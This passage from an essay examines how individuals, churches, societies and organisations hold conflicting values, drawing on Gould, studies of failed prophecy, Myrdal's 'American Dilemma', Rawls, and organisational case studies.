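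Stephen Jay Gould, an American palaeontologist, gave the best-known defence of independence in a 1997 essay and in *Rocks of Ages* (1999). He assigned science and religion separate "magisteria", a Catholic word he used for areas of teaching authority. Science covers what the universe is made of and how it works, while religion covers ultimate meaning and moral value, an area it shares with secular philosophy. Neither should settle the other's questions. Boethius also drew a boundary, but he thought that whether the world began was a question for both physics and faith, with faith having the final authority. Gould required religion to give up such claims.

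Most religions still make factual claims about the world, which Stephen Jay Gould's principle leaves to science. Christians usually hold that Jesus's tomb was empty, for example, and a camera outside it would have recorded evidence for or against them. The biologist Richard Dawkins raised this objection to Gould's principle, adding that a universe with a creator who intervenes would be a different kind of universe from one without. Gould accepted that his principle rules out claims that God has interfered with natural history in ways that only revelation can disclose. He was therefore recommending that believers revise their faith, quite thoroughly, so that they could keep it separate from science.

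Scientific findings also bear on moral questions. Experiments on trout can show an angler that he is causing needless suffering, though no experiment shows that such suffering is wrong. Gould knew that the two domains are in close contact and that many questions need both. His principle still helps in answering a scientist who claims to have derived morality from evolution, or a preacher who wants to settle the age of rocks by quoting scripture. It is less useful when a decision depends on both a value and a fact.

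### Three churches and evolution

The Catholic Church revised its teaching on human origins. In 1909 its Biblical Commission told Catholics not to doubt that Genesis records a special creation of the first man. In the encyclical *Humani Generis* (1950), Pope Pius XII allowed scholars to investigate whether the human body came from earlier living matter, provided they accepted that God creates each soul directly. John Paul II called evolution "more than a hypothesis" in 1996. These popes changed what the Church taught about the body but kept its teaching about the soul, on which they thought human dignity depended, much as Aquinas had kept the immortal soul. The revision is unfinished because Pius also forbade Catholics to suppose that the human race had many first parents, a restriction that is hard to reconcile with modern genetics.

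The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints comes closer to keeping science and doctrine separate. In 1909 its leaders declared that Adam was the first man and called the idea that humans developed from animals a theory of men. In 1931, after two senior figures had quarrelled over whether anything died before Adam, the leaders told their colleagues to leave geology, biology and anthropology to scientists. The church now says it has no official position on evolution. Students at its main university, Brigham Young, can learn about human evolution in a biology class and about Adam in a religion class.

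Jehovah's Witnesses reject the fact of evolution. Their publishers distributed millions of copies of *Life: How Did It Get Here?* (1985), which argues that living things did not evolve. They do not insist on a young earth, because they read the days of creation as long periods.

The Pew Research Center surveyed about 35,000 Americans in 2014. Evangelical Protestants, most of whom also reject human evolution, make a useful comparison.

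| Group | Members who said humans have always existed in their present form | People raised in the group who still belonged to it |
|---|---|---|
| Catholics | 29% | 59% |
| Latter-day Saints | 52% | 64% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 57% | 65% |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 74% | 34% |

The first column shows that members' beliefs can be only loosely connected to official teaching. More than a quarter of Catholics held a view their Church no longer requires, and Latter-day Saints were split nearly in half. William Bradshaw and colleagues (2018) found that students at Brigham Young University had become more accepting of evolution since the 1980s, so for some of them, keeping faith and science separate may have been a stage on the way to integrating them.

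The second column does not support the view that one strategy keeps members best. Witnesses and evangelicals both mostly reject evolution, yet evangelicals keep nearly twice the share of their children. Witnesses also expect members to preach from door to door, discourage university, and shun people who leave after baptism, and any of these could affect retention more than rejecting evolution does. By Pew's 2023–24 survey, the figure for Latter-day Saints had fallen to 54%, although their church had not changed its policy on evolution. Pew compared people's present religion with the one they grew up in, so its figures cannot show when or why someone began to doubt. Converts who never minded the conflict may also replace people who leave over science.

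Asking people why they left helps only a little. In 2011 the Barna Group, a Christian polling firm, reported that 23% of young American adults with a Christian background said the debate over creation and evolution had turned them off. But that debate may have had little effect on their faith, just as deterrence made little difference to the views of the capital punishment supporters who cited it.

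### Goetz on zealous converts

Believers who fail to connect a harmful doctrine to the rest of their lives may prevent it from doing harm. Phil Goetz (2009), in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, observes that few of the Americans who call the Bible the word of God are troubled by its commands to wear tassels or stone adulterers. People who grow up in a religion learn which parts their community has quietly agreed to ignore. Goetz compares this to immunity to a disease. Converts have not acquired it, so they sometimes try to do everything their new religion tells them. Goetz remembers missionaries' stories of new Christians who refused to let women teach them, or decided that everyone in the village must confess every wrong to everyone else.

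On this account, reasoning can remove the immunity by connecting beliefs that had been separate. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* argues that a person who believes P and works out that P implies Q is pushed to accept Q, so if P is a bad idea, good reasoning makes matters worse. Egan claimed that fragmented beliefs protect against this. But someone who finds Q appalling can give up P instead. Goetz half recommends this in advising people to listen to their feelings when a conclusion repels them, which is also part of reflective equilibrium.

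The evidence that converts are dangerous is mixed. Pew reported in 2009 that 69% of Americans who had changed religion called religion very important in their lives, compared with 62% of those who had kept their childhood faith. A commenter on Goetz's post explained this small difference by saying that changing religion takes effort, so the people who do it tend to be keen already.

The gap looks larger among violent extremists. *ISIS in America* (2015), a George Washington University report, estimated that 40% of the 71 people charged in the United States with supporting Islamic State were converts, compared with about 23% of American Muslims. But those charged are a tiny fraction of both converts and other American Muslims, and the comparison cannot show whether the converts among them became dangerous by thinking their religion through or were angry people looking for a cause.

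Goetz also suggests that radical Islam is a Westernised Islam, which appears when students bring home the habit of following beliefs to their conclusions. He cites a 2005 newspaper article by Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey for the claim that over half of 75 Muslim terrorists had attended a Western college. Bergen and Pandey reported that 53% of the attackers in four well-documented plots had attended college, not necessarily in the West. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog offer better support in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016). Among violent Islamists from Muslim countries whose field of study they could trace, nearly half had studied engineering, far more than expected. They think a liking for order and definite answers is part of the reason, which is close to Goetz's idea. They also blame poor job prospects, and engineers were not overrepresented among extremists from Saudi Arabia, where there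 was plenty of work for engineers.

Goetz also cites a Tibetan monk who gave a talk and seemed unable to follow questions about what his beliefs would imply in a different setting. One monk's response at one talk is weak evidence about Buddhism. The Dalai Lama, whom this monk assisted, wrote in 2005 that Buddhists should abandon any claim that science conclusively shows to be false.

Even if compartments keep people from acting on harmful ideas, they keep them from acting on good ones just as well. Goetz himself points out that Americans declared all people equal while keeping slaves and denying women the vote. The abolitionists who applied the declaration to slavery were behaving like the converts he describes, and their neighbours often thought them fanatics. Compartments keep a community's conduct closer to its existing customs, which is a protection only when those customs are better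 than the doctrine.

### The flood that did not come

A dated prophecy is much harder to compartmentalise than evolution, because everyone can see whether the prophecy has come true. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter studied one in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, when nothing happened, Martin received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world, and the believers, who had mostly avoided publicity, began telephoning newspapers. *When Prophecy Fails* concludes that committed believers who support one another may respond to a failed prophecy by believing more firmly and seeking converts.

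In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared the book with UFO magazines of the time and the researchers' recently unsealed notes from Festinger's archive. He found that the group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. The book describes a prediction that Martin's follower Charles Laughead sent to more than fifty editors and publishers, and claims that apparently none of them printed it, but a magazine did in September 1954. A few days before the predicted flood, Festinger and Schachter watched members trying to win over five teenage boys and noted "real proselytizing, working, pounding". Because the group had already recruited so much, its calls to newspapers are weak evidence that recruiting increased after the prophecy failed.

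The researchers also influenced what they claimed to be observing. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he ridiculed Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him and spoke at length about keeping faith. Riecken came back and said his doubts had gone, and Martin, visibly cheered, began to write the message about the saved world. Another observer had joined the group by inventing a dream in which a shining man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took this as independent confirmation. By one count, researchers and observers made up a third of the group.

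The renewed faith didn't last either. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting, and the group soon dispersed. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She went on channelling messages for decades as Sister Thedra, but Kelly searched 24 volumes of her teachings and found no defence of the prophecy or of the message that replaced it.

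Kelly's case against the book's main claim is strong. His charge that its authors knew the claim was false is harder to prove, since people attached to a theory can misread their own notes. He may also be too quick to say that belief died. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, who thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads grew more committed to UFOs afterwards. Kelly counts only faith in the specific prophecy as belief. But when Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", he gave up the prediction in a way that protected the wider outlook he cared about.

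In a Psychology Today post that QOSHE reproduces, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend cognitive dissonance theory by pointing out that it never predicted that belief would always intensify or stay intense forever. This is a fair defence of the theory, which has other evidence behind it. It is a weaker defence of *When Prophecy Fails*, which described the faith of Martin and the Laugheads as "firm, unshaken and lasting".

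Several later studies of failed prophecies, including one of a Pentecostal group in 1962 and one of Dutch Jehovah's Witnesses after 1975, found no surge in recruiting. Scholars of new religions still believed that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed the research and concluded that many do. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that this literature suffers from survivorship bias, because groups that collapse quickly are seldom studied, and that even in the published cases, groups most often end. He found that two of the five groups listed as survivors in an influential earlier review had broken up at once.

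Kelly also argues that groups survive better when they draw their prophecy from a source that many other people accept. The Millerites, American Protestants who calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in October 1844, lost most of their followers when he did not. Some who remained decided that the date was right but that the event had happened in heaven, and their successors founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members. The Millerites could still turn to a Bible that their neighbours revered, whereas Martin's followers relied on her alone, and in January one of them was still writing to ask her for another message.

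## Societies and organisations that live with conflicting values

A church can expel members who reject its doctrine, but a country usually has to accommodate people whose values conflict, and many firms and charities can't do their work without such people. The conflict can be between groups, but it can also be within most of the individual members, as Gunnar Myrdal believed it was in the United States.

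### Myrdal's American dilemma

In the late 1930s the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, invited Myrdal, a Swedish economist, to direct a study of the position of Black Americans. Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, concluded that the problem lay "in the heart of the American", by which he mainly meant white Americans. They sincerely held national ideals of liberty, equality and fair opportunity, which he called the American Creed. But self-interest, jealousy or a wish to fit in also led them to follow local customs that denied all of this to their Black neighbours.

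Myrdal wrote that even a violently prejudiced white man in a remote part of the Deep South had "a whole compartment" for the American Creed, and that almost all liberals in New England had one for prejudice. He thought both compartments influenced behaviour, which was usually a compromise between them. In his view, only this compromise could explain why Black Americans did not fare even worse in some regions.

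False beliefs helped people avoid noticing the conflict. A county official might believe in equal opportunity but spend far more on each white pupil than on each Black one. If he also believes that Black children can't benefit from more than a few years of school, he can avoid noticing the contradiction. Myrdal described conflicting values as "bridged by skewed beliefs about social reality". He thought researchers could learn how people reconciled their values by studying these errors, because the errors consistently suited the people who made them.

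He expected the Creed to gain ground, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. Research and schooling slowly correct the false beliefs.
2. People criticise one another in public and appeal to the values they all share, so more and more inconsistencies come to light.
3. Anyone whose inconsistency has come to light feels some pressure to adjust one of the two values.
4. Most people adjust the local one, because nearly everyone agrees that the general one is morally higher. A group that attacked the Creed itself would find itself increasingly isolated.

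Myrdal did not expect this to happen quickly. In the short run, people would deny the conflict or invent fantastic arguments to explain it away. The last step also depends on people continuing to respect the general values, since, as Myrdal wrote, "Facts by themselves do not improve anything". He warned that if moral cynicism spread, people might abandon the Creed and turn to fascism, which was a real possibility in 1944.

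Other sociologists doubted that the conflict troubled as many people as Myrdal supposed. Robert Merton's *Discrimination and the American Creed* (1949) treats the Creed as part of American culture, which individuals may or may not accept. Merton separated what people believe from what they do. An employer without prejudice may turn away Black applicants for fear of losing customers, and a prejudiced employer may hire them because the law requires it. A prejudiced man who discriminates may have a clear conscience, and therefore no dilemma. Campbell's *Moral Discomfort and Racial Segregation* (1961) used students at a southern university to test the idea that segregation caused a great deal of guilt. Campbell argued that Myrdal had simplified drastically, because the Creed was not the only set of norms that mattered to the students. A student who followed the rules his parents and church had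 taught him could feel that he was behaving well.

### Westie's interviews in Indianapolis

The sociologist Frank Westie tested Myrdal's theory more directly in *The American Dilemma: An Empirical Test* (1965). Interviewers asked 103 white residents of Indianapolis whether they agreed with ten general statements about democracy and fairness, and with ten specific statements that applied the same ideas to Black people. The interviewers then asked the residents to compare their answers to each pair and explain any difference.

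Nearly everyone agreed that all Americans should have equal opportunities to get ahead, but only about 60% were willing to work under a Black supervisor. More than nine in ten believed in brotherhood among men, but fewer than a third would have invited Black guests to a dinner party. On housing, many people rejected even the general principle. Only about 60% agreed that people should be free to live wherever they could afford to, and little more than a third would have accepted a Black family next door.

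When people changed an answer to remove a contradiction, they mostly changed the specific one to match the general one, as Myrdal had predicted. Others found reasons to keep both. But the study was small and took place in one northern city. The interviewers also put the two answers side by side, which people might never have done for themselves. And people could tell an interviewer that they wouldn't mind a Black supervisor after all without having to work for one.

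Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, had found a similar pattern among voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Agreement with some abstract principles reached 98%, but people divided sharply over how to apply them. Many in Tallahassee said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet a Black candidate had run a few months earlier and nobody had tried to stop him. People there behaved better than their specific opinions suggested, probably because most of them never act on such opinions.

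### Equality in principle and in practice

Later surveys allow a better test of Myrdal's prediction because they repeated the same questions for decades. Bobo's *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century* reports that in the early 1940s, 68% of white Americans thought Black and white children should go to separate schools, and 54% thought white people should have preference for jobs. By the early 1970s, almost no white Americans would defend preference in jobs or segregated transport, and national surveys had dropped both questions. By 1995, 96% said children should go to the same schools. Opinion on private life changed more slowly, and in 1990 one in five white Americans still supported laws against interracial marriage.

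Support for action against inequality did not grow to match. The more Black neighbours or pupils a question described, the fewer white people said they would live in the area or send their children to the school. Most supported extra training and outreach for minorities, but fewer supported preferences in hiring. Krysan and Moberg (2016) call this the principle-implementation gap, and report that support for policies to achieve equality in schools and jobs has always lagged behind support for the principle. Myrdal had already met people who favoured equality in the distant future but were unwilling to do anything to bring it about.

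The gap does not necessarily mean that people are compartmentalising or insincere. A father can support integrated schools and still oppose a plan that puts his six-year-old on a bus for an hour each way. Somebody who rejects hiring quotas may think equal treatment forbids them, in which case two parts of the Creed conflict. Bobo reports that researchers disagree about how often such objections are the real reason for opposition. David Sears and colleagues concluded that racial attitudes drive much of white opposition to policies aimed at helping Black people, while Paul Sniderman and Edward Carmines denied that prejudice is a main source of opposition to affirmative action. Black Americans also reject quotas, so opposition to quotas is poor evidence of prejudice. Reluctance to have more than a few Black neighbours is much harder to attribute to a principle.

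Myrdal's account of bridging beliefs has held up well, though not in the way he hoped. He expected research and education to undermine the doctrine that Black people are naturally inferior, and far fewer white Americans now profess it. But a different belief can also reconcile valuing equality with accepting racial inequality. *Black Poverty Leads White Americans to Blame Racial Inequality on Black Americans* summarises research showing that most white Americans think opportunity is already equal. The reason they most often give for racial inequality is that Black people lack motivation, narrowly ahead of a lack of educational opportunity. Someone who thinks this can sincerely value equality and see no need for a policy to achieve it.

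Nancy DiTomaso suggests in *The American Non-Dilemma* that, for many people, valuing fairness and helping their own rarely seem to conflict, so they don't have to keep the two apart. She draws on 246 interviews with white Americans, many of whom had found jobs with help from friends and relatives. They didn't regard such help as discrimination, because they had only helped people they knew and had not set out to harm anyone. But if most of the people they knew were white, the result was much the same as if they had intended harm.

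The gap now also depends on party. *The Polarization of White Racial Attitudes and Support for Racial Equality* finds that white Democrats' support for policies promoting racial equality has risen markedly, at times to about the level among Black Americans. But changes that follow the news may soon fade. The Voter Study Group reports that the shift in attitudes after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 had mostly disappeared by January 2021. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled* (2024) attributes later trends partly to declining media attention to racial justice, which led voters to give it lower priority.

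Myrdal was right, then, that the Creed would defeat the open defence of segregation, but he was too confident that people who accepted equality would do what it required. Better knowledge probably doesn't deserve most of the credit for the change, either. Black Americans protested, courts ordered schools to integrate, and Congress banned discrimination in employment in 1964, so white people had to get used to new arrangements whatever they believed. The novelist Ralph Ellison had already raised this problem in a review that Teaching American History reproduces. He admired Myrdal's account of how prejudice hides a moral conflict, but thought the solution lay only partly in the white man's free will. Myrdal also recognised material causes. According to the encyclopaedia entry *American Dilemma*, he described a vicious cycle in which white prejudice kept Black people poor and their poverty reinforced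 the prejudice. If that is right, correcting prejudiced beliefs alone would leave in place the poverty that reinforces them.

### A truce and a consensus

Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), considered how a free society could remain stable if its citizens permanently disagreed about religion and morality. They might settle for a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps because it would lose too much by breaking it. Rawls's example is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so each had reason to tolerate the other only while too weak to defeat it.

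Such a truce can end when the balance of power changes, as it did in France. In 1598, after decades of civil war, Henry IV issued the Edict of Nantes, which gave Protestants limited rights to worship and let them keep garrisons in a number of fortified towns. Louis XIII defeated them in the 1620s and took the garrisons away. Louis XIV revoked what remained of the edict in 1685.

Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which each side supports the same political principles for reasons drawn from its own values. A devout Christian may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while a follower of John Stuart Mill may support it because he thinks people need to be free to try different ways of living. To tell such a consensus from a truce, Rawls asks whether each side would still keep to the principles if it became much stronger. The Catholic Church came to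 support religious freedom in roughly this way in 1965, when the Second Vatican Council based a right to it on the dignity of the human person. Because this reason comes from Catholic teaching, it applies equally in countries where nearly everyone is Catholic and in those where few people are.

In an overlapping consensus, each citizen has to integrate the shared principles with her own doctrine, but different citizens' doctrines can still conflict. The Christian and the follower of Mill can vote for the same constitution without ever agreeing on why it is right. Rawls also allowed that many people would first accept the principles without working out how they relate to their other beliefs. If they later noticed a conflict, he thought they might well revise their doctrine rather than the principles, because by then they would have seen how well the principles worked. He was relying on people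 to compartmentalise at first and integrate later, which is roughly what Myrdal also expected.

Critics object that Rawls obtains agreement by limiting who has to agree. The consensus covers only "reasonable" doctrines, and part of being reasonable is not wanting to use the state to impose one's religion or morality on others. A man who believes that his neighbours will burn in hell unless the government closes their temple has a powerful reason to reject the principles, and calling him unreasonable does not answer that reason. Rawls could say that he was asking whether a just society could last, not how to persuade everybody. That describes his project fairly, but it means the stability of the consensus depends on how many people find that political fairness outweighs everything else they care about.

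The philosopher Michael Sandel made a related point using the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the country to set aside the question of whether slavery was wrong and let each territory decide. Lincoln answered that setting it aside made sense only if slavery was not a grave wrong. Rawls could reply that slavery violates the shared principles themselves, so Douglas was not offering an overlapping consensus. But people in 1858 did not yet share those principles, and they could not have reached them without arguing about the morality of slavery.

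In The Tanner Lectures, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a particular outcome without settling the theory behind it. Such agreements suit judges, who have limited time, have to work with colleagues who see the world differently, and should respect one another's deepest commitments. For example, three judges may agree that a city must let a group march through the centre, one because she prizes free speech, another because previous courts allowed similar marches, and the third because the city's reasons for refusing were poor. This kind of agreement is easier to reach than a consensus on principles, but it gives less guidance in new cases.

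### Firms that attend to one goal at a time

Richard Cyert and James March argue in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that organisations seldom resolve their conflicts. They describe a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. The sales department wants plenty of stock to deliver quickly, the finance department wants less money tied up in stock, and the factory wants to make one product for weeks at a time. Firms mostly live with these conflicts through what Cyert and March call quasi-resolution. Each department solves its own part of the problem, and the firm treats each goal as a minimum to reach rather than something to maximise.

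Suppose sales needs at least 800 units in stock and finance will pay for no more than 1,000. Any figure between 800 and 1,000 satisfies both, and nobody has to weigh late deliveries against the cost of the stock. If a recession leads finance to lower its limit to 600, no figure satisfies both. The firm may then attend to the goals in turn, cutting its stock until customers complain and building it up again until the bank complains. Cyert and March compare this to a political organisation that responds to pressure to move both left and right by doing first one and then the other. Because time passes between the two decisions, few people compare them.

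Spare resources, which Cyert and March call organisational slack, make it much easier for an organisation to live with conflicting values. A profitable firm can meet several demands that would conflict if it had less money. This coexistence should therefore last in good years and be most likely to break down when money runs short, which is also when a bad decision does the most damage.

### Firewalls, cycling and casuistry

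Governments have similar methods for values that nobody expects to reconcile. Students of policy usually picture officials as balancing such values against each other. Thacher and Rein (2004), in *Managing value conflict in public policy*, describe three alternatives:

- **Firewalls.** The government makes different institutions responsible for different values. For example, the US Atomic Energy Commission used to promote nuclear power and also regulate its safety, until Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974.
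- **Cycling.** Officials emphasise one value for a time and then the other. A child protection service may work hard to keep families together until a child dies at home, then remove more children until people complain that it is breaking up families.
- **Casuistry.** Officials compare a new case with earlier ones in which the same values clashed, and look for the closest match.

Thacher and Rein argue that each method can be rational in some institutions, so governments don't always need a common measure for their values. *Value conflict and policy change* builds on their work and distinguishes six responses in all. One addition is incrementalism, in which a government moves towards one value in steps small enough to avoid open conflict.

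Two of the three methods, firewalls and cycling, keep values apart. A firewall separates them much as Walzer's walls separate spheres of social life, though somebody still has to decide what to do when the two agencies' orders conflict. Cycling separates them in time, which tends to harm whoever depends on the value that is out of favour, such as the children who die before the policy changes. Casuistry is closer to an open conflict, because the official considers both values whenever she compares two cases, and her decisions build up into a rough set of priorities. Sunstein defends a form of casuistry in law, arguing that some lawmaking properly happens when judges apply a rule to the case before them.

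### Idealists and pragmatists in a food cooperative

Two long field studies show how people maintain such arrangements from day to day. In *Functions of Dysfunction* (2014), Blake Ashforth and Peter Reingen studied a natural food cooperative in the United States, using observation, interviews and measures of members' relationships. The cooperative existed to promote a better way of producing and sharing food, but it also had to pay its staff and suppliers. Its active members had divided into idealists, who spoke for the mission, and pragmatists, who spoke for the business, and the two groups often fought.

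Ashforth and Reingen found that the division between the groups partly reflected a division within their members, many of whom cared about both the mission and the business. An idealist who privately worried about the rent could avoid an inner conflict by leaving that worry to the pragmatists and then blaming them for thinking about money. Pragmatists could do the same with their ideals. This made each member's own thinking simpler, but it was quite unfair to their colleagues.

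The quarrels between the cooperative's idealists and pragmatists were unpleasant, but they kept both groups' values alive. The arrangement lasted because decisions favoured one group and then the other, so neither lost for long enough to give up or leave together. Members also had customary ways of making peace after a fight, which let them go on working together. And the cooperative needed both groups, since it might have gone bankrupt without the pragmatists and would have become an ordinary grocer's without the idealists.

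### A social enterprise in Cambodia

In *Bowing before Dual Gods* (2019), Wendy Smith and Marya Besharov used interviews, observation and internal records to trace the first ten years of Digital Divide Data. The organisation opened in Phnom Penh in 2001 to employ disadvantaged Cambodians, including people with disabilities, who typed printed documents into computers for paying clients. The clients wanted accurate work on time, but the people the founders most wanted to help often needed the most training before they could do it.

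The leaders kept changing their practices, for instance by reconsidering whom to hire, how to train them and how fast to grow, without settling how much each aim should count. Over time they also changed what they meant by success, putting more weight on whether employees moved on to better jobs elsewhere. Smith and Besharov call this "structured flexibility", because two features stayed in place while the practices changed. The first was that the leaders saw the aims as conflicting but also dependent on each other, since the organisation could not employ anyone without clients and had no reason to exist without its mission. The second was what Smith and Besharov call guardrails, meaning people, formal structures and outside partners committed to one aim or the other. Those who cared most about the mission objected if the leaders went too far towards profit, and those with business experience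 objected if costs got out of hand.

In this case only the guardrails were separate. The leaders lived with an open conflict, and the specialists around them kept them from gradually overlooking either side of it. The cooperative had less of this among its leaders and relied more on its two groups opposing each other without either winning.

Both organisations were still operating when the researchers studied them, so the studies are open to the same survivorship bias as the research on failed prophecies. The studies show how these two organisations maintained conflicting values, but not how often the same methods work.

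### When different people hold the values

A group, unlike a single mind, can give each value to someone who holds it wholeheartedly. An angler who sets aside his concern for trout when he fishes on Saturdays has nobody to remind him of it. An angling club could appoint a welfare officer to think about the trout on those days and give her the right to speak at meetings. She and the man who runs the competitions need not feel torn, although the club as a whole is divided. The club can also outvote her and still let her go on objecting, which isn't possible in the committee with vetoes that some theorists use to model a single agent.

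But a group can lose a value more completely than a person can. The angler's concern for animals may lie dormant for years and return when his daughter asks a question. If the welfare officer resigns and nobody replaces her, the club loses that concern, and the remaining members may not notice. An organisation that wants to keep two values apart has to keep recruiting people who hold each of them, and give them enough money and power to influence decisions. Separate responsibilities also make it easy for people to say that a problem belongs to someone else, as MacIntyre's railway supervisor did.

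Groups can also stay divided for reasons that have no counterpart in one person. Myrdal observed that many white people would have accepted different relations with Black people if they became the general rule, but not as an exception to the existing one. A restaurant owner in 1950 might have been willing to serve Black customers if every restaurant in town did, but afraid of losing his white customers if he went first. Hundreds of owners could think this way and keep the town segregated even though none of them wanted it. Persuading them one at a time would change little, whereas a law that bound them all at once could change a great deal.

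It is also harder to tell whether a group endorses its arrangement. A person who neglects one of his values must decide for himself whether he can live with that, but in a society the people who defend an arrangement are often not the ones it burdens. Most white Americans of the 1940s supported separate schools, but Bobo notes that Black Americans had long rejected segregation, so asking only the white majority would have revealed little about whether the arrangement deserved to last. People who are too heavily burdened can sometimes leave. Club members who care about trout can leave and start a conservation society, but the angler still has both his values wherever he goes.
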